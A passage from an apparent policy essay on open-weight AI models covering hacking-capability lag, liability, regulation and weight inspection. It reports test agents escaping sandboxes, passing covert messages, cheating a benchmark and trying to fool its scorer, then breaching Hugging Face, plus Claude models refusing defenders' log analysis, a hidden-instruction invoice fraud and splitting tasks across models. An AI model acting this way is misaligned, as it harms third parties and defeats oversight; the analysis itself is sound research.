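Agents can also do harm together without colluding, because each may handle only part of the task. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) split harmful tasks into parts. They gave the difficult but innocent-looking parts to a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but plainly malicious parts to a weaker model that doesn't refuse them. The combination succeeded much more often than either model alone.

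This result involves a person directing several models, not agents deciding to cooperate. It still applies to loosely coordinated agents, because a person could buy each part of the work from a different operator without any operator seeing anything alarming. Open-weight models make the weaker model easy to obtain. Testing models one at a time, including before release, would underestimate the danger. But we can't tell from the experiment how often people would succeed in a real market, where some operators might ask what the work was for.

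### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum where agents post, comment and vote while people watch, seemed to offer evidence on a much larger scale. It opened in late January 2026, and Meta bought it in March. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts more than two million registered agents and assumes that no people take part in the discussions.

That assumption is doubtful. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) reports that checks on whether a person or an agent was operating an account were weak or absent. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour and estimates how the autonomous share changed over time. Any such figure is an inference, since a person can write a post for an agent or tell it what to write about.

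The number of accounts is also a poor guide to the number of independent operators. In the site's first days, the security company Wiz accessed its exposed database and found about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million agents, an average of nearly 90 each. The exposure also allowed outsiders to take control of agents on the site. Nor does the number of accounts show how many base models the agents used. If thousands of agents ran the same model, similar posts would be a sign of shared training rather than agreement.

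Much of the activity on Moltbook involved little real exchange. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received almost 97% of the upvotes, a more unequal split than in human social networks. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the site was largely a superficial imitation of a human forum, or that agents' social behaviour is very different from ours.

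*Form Without Function* (2026) cites a study in which some agents shared risky instructions and others enforced norms. The number of risky posts does not measure harm unless we also know how many agents followed the instructions, and an agent's owner may have asked for a post as a joke.

Moltbook is useful for studying how text spreads among agents, and its exposed database shows how one badly secured site can undermine thousands of operators. But Moltbook is weak evidence about cooperation, because its agents had no supply to share or deal to honour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 cooperated on a demanding task, but they had a single operator.

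### An experiment with real owners

None of these studies combines the features that matter most in an ecosystem of independent operators.

| Evidence | Base models in one group | Could the agents talk? | Agents in a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving test | One, fine-tuned in two ways | No | 2 |
| Original GovSim | One | Yes | 5 |
| Mixed GovSim groups | Two | Yes | 5 |
| Copying games | Up to three | No | 4 or 64 |
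| GPT-4 pricing and auctions | One | Only through prices or bids | 2 |
| Moltbook | Unknown | Yes | Over two million accounts |

The agents in the games also had no separate owners with money at stake, and they could not leave for a better partner.

A better experiment would recruit real organisations, give each a purchasing budget, and let it keep whatever its agent saved. Each organisation would write its agent's instructions, but researchers would assign the base models at random. In half the markets, all the agents would run the same model, and in the other half, each would run a different one. Any consistent difference between the two halves would come from the models and not from the kind of organisation that prefers them.

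The market should give the agents a chance to fail in all three ways. Joint orders would test for miscoordination, and researchers could count how many arrived exactly once. Shortages would test for conflict, measured by how many gloves one buyer hoarded while another went without. Auctions would test for collusion. Researchers would know what the gloves were worth to each buyer, so they could calculate the competitive price in advance.

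Half of the markets of each kind should also let agents leave and trade elsewhere. Suppose a hospital's agent can gain $3,000 by hoarding once, after which the other hospital stops sharing supplies with it, at a cost of $1,000 a month. If the chance that they continue to deal with each other from one month to the next is *q*, the expected cost of hoarding is

$1,000 × *q*/(1 − *q*).

Hoarding costs $9,000 when *q* = 0.9 and $1,000 when *q* = 0.5, and it pays only when *q* is below 0.75. An easy exit could therefore encourage cheating, because a cheat can move on to a new partner, but it also lets the victim leave. Only an experiment in which agents can leave would show which effect is larger.

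To estimate a failure rate to within about 10 percentage points, the researchers would need roughly 100 markets for each of the four combinations. This would cost far more than the existing simulations, though each organisation could take part in several markets if the analysis accounted for the overlap. Human buyers should also trade in some markets under the same rules, because people hoard supplies and fix prices too. Without that comparison, we wouldn't know whether using agents had made these problems worse.

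## Whether wide access helps defenders or attackers more

Even a well-run market does little to protect a hospital from someone who wants to break into its network, because the intruder doesn't want to trade with the hospital. The hospital's safety depends partly on whether AI models help its security staff more than they help the intruder.

The July 2026 letter says defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. In Anthropic's reply, Amodei rejects the stronger claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. Both positions could be right. A hospital, for example, may need a capable model to defend itself and still be worse off if every criminal gets one too.

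Suppose 100 people try to break into hospital computer systems each year and ten succeed. If a new open-weight model raises the number of attackers to 200, hospitals are better off only if their own use of the model cuts the attackers' success rate below 5%. Hospitals can already rent closed models, and some attackers find ways to misuse those models. The effect of open weights therefore depends on what they give each side that closed providers would refuse or could not supply.

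### How far open-weight models lag in hacking

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how soon attackers could run open-weight models that match the best closed ones at hacking. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, two of the strongest open models at the time.

The first test had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and eight would normally need an expert with at least ten years' experience. The other 44 fell in between. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second test was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model's result was its average over ten attempts.

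| Open-weight model | Closed models it matched on short tasks | Result on the simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2 fits that range well. DeepSeek V4 Pro was more than seven months behind on the network, because it lost to a model that was not the best closed model of its day.

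The simulated networks had no defenders watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that did well there might fail against a guarded company. AISI also used only a few networks. But it did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models, as a determined attacker would. Attacks with open-weight models also cost less. A full-length attempt on the network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 with Claude Opus.

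AISI warned that its figures could not be used to predict how soon open-weight models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models whose hacking ability had jumped in April. The joint UK AISI and CAISI assessment of Kimi K3, last updated on 12 August, partly answers that question. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same network attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times.

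The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself, once someone had given it a way in. It was much weaker at the harder task of exploiting browser flaws. Given 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, it never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. The assessment does not give the lag in months, but Kimi K3 had clearly not caught up with the April models by July. The security company Irregular reached a similar view in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It found Kimi K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks, but could not verify any success on its hardest set of challenges.

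### What defenders can do with the time

AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. For a few months, defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws, while attackers can't yet run anything as capable without safeguards. Whether this is long enough depends on how quickly organisations install the fixes.

Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* estimates that organisations take about 55 days after a patch is available to repair half of the serious flaws that attackers are known to use. About 8% are still unrepaired after a year. If organisations repair the same share of the remaining flaws each month between those two points, about 34% are unrepaired after four months and 20% after seven.

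Even these figures are too optimistic, because the lag begins when the closed model appears, before anyone has written the patch. Suppose a researcher needs 45 days to find a flaw using the new model, and the software's maker needs another 30 to publish a patch. With a four-month lag, users have about 45 days left to install it, and more than half of the vulnerable systems will still be unpatched when an equally capable open-weight model arrives. With a seven-month lag, users have about 135 days, and about 31% of the systems will still be unpatched.

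Organisations take longer to fix flaws in some equipment. Verizon's 2025 Data Breach Investigations Report examined flaws in devices at the edge of a network, such as the gateways that let staff log in from home. Organisations fully repaired only about 54% of these flaws during the year, although attackers can reach the devices directly from the internet.

The organisations still exposed when the lag ends will often be those least able to protect themselves. A small clinic may have no security staff. A large hospital may own a scanner that still works but no longer gets software updates from its maker. A longer lag won't help there, though the hospital can separate the scanner from the rest of its network.

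AI can help people find flaws and write patches faster. It speeds up installation less, because a hospital, for example, has to test a patch and find a time when it can safely switch the system off. Defenders also lose some of their preparation time if they can't access the best closed models, or if those models refuse to work on security problems, as Hugging Face discovered.

### The attack on Hugging Face

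In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran each agent in a separate sandbox meant to have no internet access, but all the agents fetched software packages through one shared service, Artifactory.

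According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began in May, when agents in training runs began leaving each other notes in Artifactory. One wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By 26 May some had reached the internet through a flaw in the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. OpenAI took the compromised service offline, blocked the flaws it knew about, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists these among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

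The next day the agents found another way to communicate, by writing messages in folder names. Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

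Many of these agents were supposed to exploit a flaw that could not be exploited. Within hours they worked out how to generate the flags anyway. But they expected the scoring system to also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated, so they looked for ways to fool it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets, but Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. As far as the researchers know, OpenAI had never built this transcript check.

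On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents. On 11 July another agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal their own credentials while processing it. A second flaw let the agents run commands. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to administrator access to several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

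The harm to customers was limited. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later finding that the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets, which appeared to relate to the cyber tests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no tampering with the public models on its site.

Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its AI-assisted monitoring and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the intrusion a day later. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the unreleased research model behind most of the attack, which also involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

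*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that two Claude models refused to analyse the log of the attack, which contained more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face's staff then gave the log to GLM-5.2, running on their own machines. They say the work took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left their systems.

### What the attack is evidence for

The incident supports the claim that defenders sometimes need a model that no provider can switch off or restrict. It also weakens the idea that keeping weights closed is enough to contain dangerous abilities. OpenAI never intended to release the main model in the attack, but still lost control of what the model did.

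However, OpenAI could end the episode by shutting its models down. No single company could have done that if 700 separate operators had been running downloaded copies. A model that will read attack commands for Hugging Face will also do so for criminals.

The case is weaker evidence that open weights protected Hugging Face. The company had detected the intrusion before it gave the log to GLM-5.2, so the model only sped up the investigation. A closed model could probably have done the same work if its provider had allowed it. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues that the provider could not verify that the log came from Hugging Face's own systems, and might have made an exception if it had proof. The point is reasonable, though OpenMined, a non-profit, has a stake in it because it develops technology for supplying such proof. Hugging Face says that the episode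 is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

This case also doesn't show what criminals could do with today's open-weight models. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on its own computers, and it had trained the main model to be unusually persistent. Few criminal groups could run that many agents or train a model that way. In *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors security threats, judges that only the speed and autonomy of the attack were new. It recommends familiar remedies that a hospital can adopt without any AI model, such as isolating any system that runs outside code and replacing credentials often.

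### Why biology is different

A software company can copy a finished patch at almost no cost, and a computer can install it overnight. Vaccines take much longer, even when they are easy to design. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but the US regulator did not authorise it until December. Researchers had to test it on thousands of volunteers and wait to see who fell ill. Factories then had to make the doses, and health services had to deliver them. This delay is why Amodei is concerned about biology.

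An outbreak also grows while people wait. If infections double every five days, a 60-day delay multiplies them by 2¹², or about 4,000.

Preparation time is also less useful here. A defender who finds a software flaw early can fix it before anyone attacks, but no country can vaccinate its people against every virus that someone might build. Six months' warning would mainly help with defences that work against many diseases, such as air filters, stocks of masks and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, but large improvements in these would probably take longer.

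But attacking is harder too, because an attacker has to succeed in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps novices with laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks using either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Together, the tasks resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic material.

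The main result was null. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it. Only nine people completed it in total, so by a standard calculation the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 6. The trial therefore can't rule out that the models nearly doubled the completion rate.

The other results are weak evidence of a modest benefit. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. None of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

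If open-weight models lag by six to eight months, the best of them would have matched these mid-2025 models in early 2026. The trial is a rough guide to open-weight models of that period, but newer ones may help more. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, finds that the best models beat experts with doctorates by up to 60% on open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, and also outperform them at writing experimental protocols and working out why experiments fail.

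Help with failed experiments could matter a great deal to a novice. But written tests don't measure what a novice can do with a model in a laboratory, and the models in the trial had also seemed strong on such tests. The newer results are a good reason to repeat the trial, but only weak evidence of how it would turn out.

### Separate answers for software and disease

The balance differs even within cybersecurity, because finding a flaw, installing a repair and investigating a break-in put defenders in different positions.

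| Area | Who probably gains more from wide access | Evidence that would change this |
|---|---|---|
| Software whose makers repair it quickly | Defenders, because makers can search their own code before release and one patch can protect every user | A lasting rise in attacks through flaws that have no patch yet |
| Organisations that patch slowly or can't patch | Attackers, once open-weight models match the closed models that can find the flaws | Patching times well below the lag, or repeated failure of open-weight models against actively defended networks |
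| Investigating a break-in | Defenders, while hosted models refuse the work | Closed providers that approve security teams in advance and serve them reliably in an emergency |
| Biology | Attackers, if a model gives novices substantial practical help; the 2025 trial did not establish that any model does | A large trial showing little benefit from current models, or defences that could contain a new virus within weeks |

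The judgement on biology is the least certain, but researchers could improve it fairly cheaply. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, a trial would need about 640 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate with AI, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. It should use the best closed models, since open-weight models will probably reach the same level some months later. If novices with AI did clearly better, developers would have a strong reason to withhold the weights of similarly capable models. If the confidence interval were narrow and close to no effect, the case for withholding them would be much weaker, at least until better models appeared.

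## Who answers for harm, and where the law can act

Even if wide access helps defenders overall, some frauds and accidents will happen, and the victims will want compensation. With an open-weight model, several parties may have contributed to the loss, and some may be impossible to find.

### A loss of $400,000

Suppose a large developer publishes a model's weights. An anonymous user fine-tunes the model to process invoices and uploads the derivative to a hub, and a host offers it to paying customers. One customer, a small company that buys supplies for twenty clinics, connects the model to a bank account holding the clinics' money. A fraudster then emails the company an invoice with a hidden instruction to treat a new bank account as already approved. The model sends $400,000 to that account, and the fraudster disappears.

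| Party | What it controlled | What it knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, testing and the decision to publish | The model sometimes obeys instructions hidden in documents, as its documentation warned | Trained the model to resist them better |
| Fine-tuner | The extra training and the description of the derivative | It had rewarded the model for clearing invoices quickly and had not retested it | Repeated the developer's tests and published the results |
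| Host | The service, its logs and any filters | Very little about how customers used the model | Scanned documents for hidden text |
| Purchasing company | Instructions, tools and payment limits | The agent could pay any amount to a new account | Made a person approve each new account |

The purchasing company had the cheapest remedy. One approval step would probably have prevented the loss, whatever was wrong with the model.

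Dries Buytaert, founder of the web-publishing project Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es) that responsibility should fall on whoever controlled the relevant choice. A model can propose a payment, but people decide whether the system around it may make it. He would make developers responsible for testing and release, distributors for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for permissions, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this to American drunk-driving law. Drivers must obey an alcohol limit, but in many states a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer may also have to compensate the victim.

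Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, based on a 2024 workshop held with GitHub, divides the work in a similar way. It notes that a host running a model on its own servers can monitor use much as an application developer can. It also distinguishes misuse from recklessness. Product safety rules can make a careless purchasing company more careful, but they won't stop a fraudster.

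Blame should depend on what each party disclosed as well as what it controlled, because people rely on what others tell them. If the developer had known about the weakness and hidden it, its share of the blame should be much larger, even though it controlled nothing on the day of the payment.

### When nobody can pay

Suppose a court puts 60% of the blame on the purchasing company, 30% on the fine-tuner and 10% on the developer. The purchasing company has only $50,000, and nobody can identify the fine-tuner. If each party owes only its own share, the clinics recover $50,000 from the company and $40,000 from the developer, or $90,000 of the $400,000 they lost. Some legal systems instead apply joint and several liability, which lets victims collect the whole sum from any party at fault. The clinics would then recover everything, but the developer would pay $350,000 despite having only 10% of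 the blame.

The first rule lets a company with few assets take risks at other people's expense. The second makes developers liable for harm caused by strangers whose systems they can't see. Careful developers might then stop publishing weights, while those beyond the reach of the courts continued.

Compulsory insurance for operators who handle other people's money would avoid both problems. If one in 1,000 of these operators suffers a $400,000 loss each year, the annual premium would be about $400 plus the insurer's costs. The insurer would also have a reason to demand an approval step. But operators who already ignore the law would probably not buy insurance.

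The principle of control is harder to apply to the agents that Hu and Rong describe, which run on infrastructure that no one can switch off. Someone who launches such an agent may have no control over it by the time it causes harm. A court can still hold that person responsible for launching it without a way to stop it. If nobody can identify the person, or if another agent created the agent, the victims have no one to sue and could recover their losses only from their own insurance or a public compensation fund.

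Europe's revised Product Liability Directive would not help the clinics either. It covers products that enter the market after 9 December 2026, including software, and people injured by a defective product don't have to prove that its maker was negligent. However, it excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and it doesn't compensate businesses for lost money. In the United States, such claims mostly depend on state law. In November 2026 the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for specific liability rules for AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

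### What the EU asks of open-source developers

Compensation comes after harm, while the EU AI Act sets duties beforehand. For general-purpose models, those duties fall on the "provider", the party that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), when a developer uploads a model to a hub, the provider is the developer, not the hub, even if the download is free or the developer is outside Europe. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

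A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, or single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, images or video. Article 53 of the Act and related provisions exempt developers of open-source models from only some duties.

| Duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for the authorities | Exempt | Required |
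| Give information to companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Exempt | Required |
| Adopt a copyright policy | Required | Required |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Required | Required |
| Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect against cyberattacks | Not required | Required |

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its design and use. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model without paying. A research-only licence doesn't qualify, nor does one that requires further permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences would therefore not qualify, because they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get further permission. A developer may still sell optional support,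 or forbid particular dangerous uses if the restriction is proportionate.

According to the Commission, open-source models are exempt because they help research and the economy, and because publishing them already provides much of the transparency that the documents would. But publication doesn't make a model less useful for a cyberattack or a biological attack, so models with systemic risk lose the exemption.

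The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A common estimate of training compute is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of parameters active for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. DeepSeek-V3, on which DeepSeek-R1 is based, has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is only a third of the threshold. The Commission can also designate a smaller model if it is as capable as the most advanced ones, and it may need to use this power often for efficiently trained open-weight models.

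Two of the duties also fit open weights poorly. A developer can't report an incident that happens on a private machine without being told about it, and protecting weights from theft achieves nothing once anyone can download them.

### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

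Few people who fine-tune a model will come close to the threshold. Suppose the invoice model's base was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so the fine-tuner would need to train it on about 5 trillion more tokens to reach the threshold. A large collection of invoices might contain 50 million tokens, one hundred-thousandth of that amount. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the threshold is meant to spare most people who adapt models. Someone who crosses it has to document only the modification, unless the original model has systemic risk, in which case the full set of safety duties applies.

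This test relies on computing power, which measures effort rather than danger. Removing a model's refusals takes very little computing, yet it may increase the risk far more than months of training on medical texts. The Commission could argue that removing refusals is a significant change in systemic risk regardless of the test's result, but a court might disagree.

A developer can also shift the duties by clearly excluding Europe from a model's distribution. If a European company builds the model into its product anyway, that company becomes the provider. It may then have to document training that it never saw.

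Ordinary operators have separate duties. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that chatbots have had to identify themselves as automated since 2 August 2026. Stricter rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. An agent that buys gloves is probably not high-risk, so the purchasing company in the example would have few duties under the Act.

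### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on developers took effect in August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models itself, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 93, it can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

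On 29 August, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered safety and security, including how developers monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies also received requests, but links the figure of 30 to the safety questions. The Commission has not named the companies, and a request is not a finding that a company broke the law.

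Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French developer Mistral have signed it, but Meta has not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Companies that don't sign have to prove compliance in another way and can expect more questions.

These powers are useful before a release, and they give developers a reason to be careful with the next model. They have less effect on a model that is already public, since a recall would only end downloads from the developer's own page. The Commission might also struggle to collect a fine from a developer with no office or income in Europe. An exempt open-source developer doesn't need a European representative, so the authorities may have nobody in Europe to contact.

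### Voluntary testing in the United States

The American federal government has relied on cooperation instead. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* explains that officials use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the scheme covers, and that the director of the National Security Agency makes the final decision. The order expressly creates no licence or permit requirement for releasing a model.

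On 4 August the White House told American AI companies that its framework for testing AI models would not cover open-weight models, including those from China, according to people familiar with the meeting cited in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported an exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The exact terms are unclear because the White House had still not published the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

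Since the scheme is voluntary, the exemption doesn't remove any legal duty. CAISI can still download and test open-weight models, as it did with GLM-5.2. But the government loses a chance to find problems while the developer can still fix them.

The order does affect operators in one way, by directing the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers or steal data (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). These acts were already crimes, and it makes no difference whether the model used is open or closed.

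### State laws

California and New York regulate the largest developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU threshold. Their developers must report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours.

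Neither law exempts open-weight models. But training DeepSeek-V3 took only about a thirtieth of California's threshold for computing power, so the law might not cover a capable model trained with so little. Neither state's law would have required the purchasing company to add an approval step.

Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in hiring or promotion, and has required them to tell workers when they use it for such decisions. These duties are the same whether an employer rents a closed model or runs its own derivative of an open one. Regulating the operator works well with open weights because the authorities don't need to find out who trained the model, but it protects people only from the harms the law covers.

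Congress could override some of these laws. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June that a bipartisan draft would temporarily replace certain state rules. Lau and colleagues report that by November a sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act was rewriting it to override only state laws that are less strict. The rewritten bill would also expand safety incident reporting.

### Releases and services in China

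China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of August 2023, apply to companies that offer AI-generated content to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. A provider must stop illegal content, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. If its service could influence public opinion, it also needs a security assessment and must register its algorithm.

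The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. Moonshot therefore has duties for its Kimi chatbot, as would a Chinese host that offered the same model to the public. A hospital that ran the downloaded weights only for its own purchasing would be exempt. The measures set no separate duties for publishing weights.

Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper write in The Wire China that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, urged developers of open models in 2025 to assess security flaws more thoroughly. A think tank linked to the government also tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. A Chinese company may find a request from the regulator hard to refuse, but foreigners can't easily tell what the company agreed to do.

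### What each point of control can reach

Europe, the United States and China mostly regulate developers and public services. The table compares these with other places where the law could act.

| Point of control | What the law can reach | What escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Testing, documents and the decision to publish | Copies already downloaded; developers with no assets in the country |
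| Hub | New downloads, false descriptions and files known to be dangerous | Other hubs, direct file-sharing and saved copies |
| Host | Rented models, with logs of how customers use them | Operators with their own hardware; hosts abroad |
| Chip supplier | New data centres and large training runs | Chips already sold, consumer graphics cards and training spread over many sites |
| Payment and identity services | Agents that spend money or need to prove who runs them, whatever model they use | Harm that needs no payment; stolen identities |
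| Operator | Permissions, approval steps, insurance and compensation | Anonymous or insolvent operators |

A model-hosting hub is easy to regulate but also easy to replace. China blocks Hugging Face, yet Loke and Casper report that Chinese companies' models account for 41% of the site's downloads. Blocking a hub can therefore cut off a country's own citizens without stopping its developers from reaching users elsewhere.

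If one host cuts off a customer, the customer can move to another host or rent computing power from strangers through online markets that Hu and Rong describe, such as Akash and io.net. Some services add sealed hardware that prevents even the machine's administrator from seeing what it runs.

Chip suppliers have the most influence over new, very large models. Nvidia has announced that it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are. A location check can reveal smuggling, but not what model a chip is running. Large training runs also don't always need a single large data centre. Hu and Rong cite Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that separate participants trained together over the public internet.

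Payment services could have stopped the $400,000 fraud without knowing anything about AI. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name on a transfer matches the name on the account. If the fraudster's account was in a different name, the bank would have sent a warning. The purchasing company would still have needed to make its agent stop when it received the warning. A registry of agents could add a check on who runs the supplier's agent.

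A private copy on someone's computer is the hardest case, because developers, hubs, hosts and chip suppliers can no longer control it. The law can usually act only when the owner uses the model to do something that other people can detect, such as moving money or entering a network. This may be enough to deal with fraud, because the fraudster has to collect the money somewhere, but not with someone designing a pathogen, unless a supplier of synthetic DNA notices a suspicious order.

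I think governments should rely mainly on operators and payment services for ordinary losses, and on developers for catastrophic ones. After a model's release, an approval step or insurance can limit the damage from fraud, but neither can contain an epidemic.

Buytaert would let a government block a release only on clear evidence that the release carries a large marginal risk of catastrophe and that blocking it would substantially reduce the danger rather than move the release to another country. The second condition is hard for either the United States or China to meet alone.

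### Inspecting the same weights

Loke and Casper consider open-weight models an unusually promising subject for cooperation between the United States and China. American and Chinese evaluators can download the same weights and run the same tests without access to each other's laboratories. Both governments also want open models to thrive, and a serious incident could turn the public in both countries against these models.

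They propose starting with a technical working group, informed by leading developers, that would meet regularly to share concerns and good practice. If this worked, the group could develop common standards for high-risk open-weight models, and later agree on capabilities that no model should have. No treaty would be needed at first. They warn that either side might use safety standards against the other in their economic rivalry.

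Some checks would need very little trust. Each side could confirm that it had the same weights by computing a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Both could then measure how often the model refused harmful requests, remove its safeguards, and compare how well it performed on hacking or biology tests. If a Chinese laboratory reported that a model failed every test but American evaluators found it passed half, the two sides could repeat the work and look for the reason.

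The weights would not show what data the developer used, whether it had permission to use that data, or which chips it trained the model on. A test can establish that a model has a dangerous ability, but if the test finds none, the evaluators may simply not have used the model well enough. Backdoors are harder still to find. If one phrase in 10 million triggers hidden behaviour and evaluators try 100,000 phrases at random, they have a 1% chance of finding the trigger.

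Inspection also can't show what people do with their copies, or which model a foreign company is running behind its service. It reveals nothing about models a government keeps secret, which Amodei considers the greater danger. A deal on open weights could encourage a country to keep its most capable models closed.

Inspecting a model's weights before release would require its developer to hand them to a rival government, so inspection would again depend on trust. Outsiders can test a model before release, as British and American evaluators did with Kimi K3, but only in the ways its developer allows.

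As a compromise, each government could test its own country's models before release, then give the other a sealed record of the results and the hash of the weights. After release, the other side could open the record and repeat the tests. This wouldn't prevent a dangerous release, but a government that lied about the results would risk exposure within weeks. The two sides would first have to agree on tests that both could see, but the June order classifies the American tests of hacking ability.

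## What organisations gain and risk

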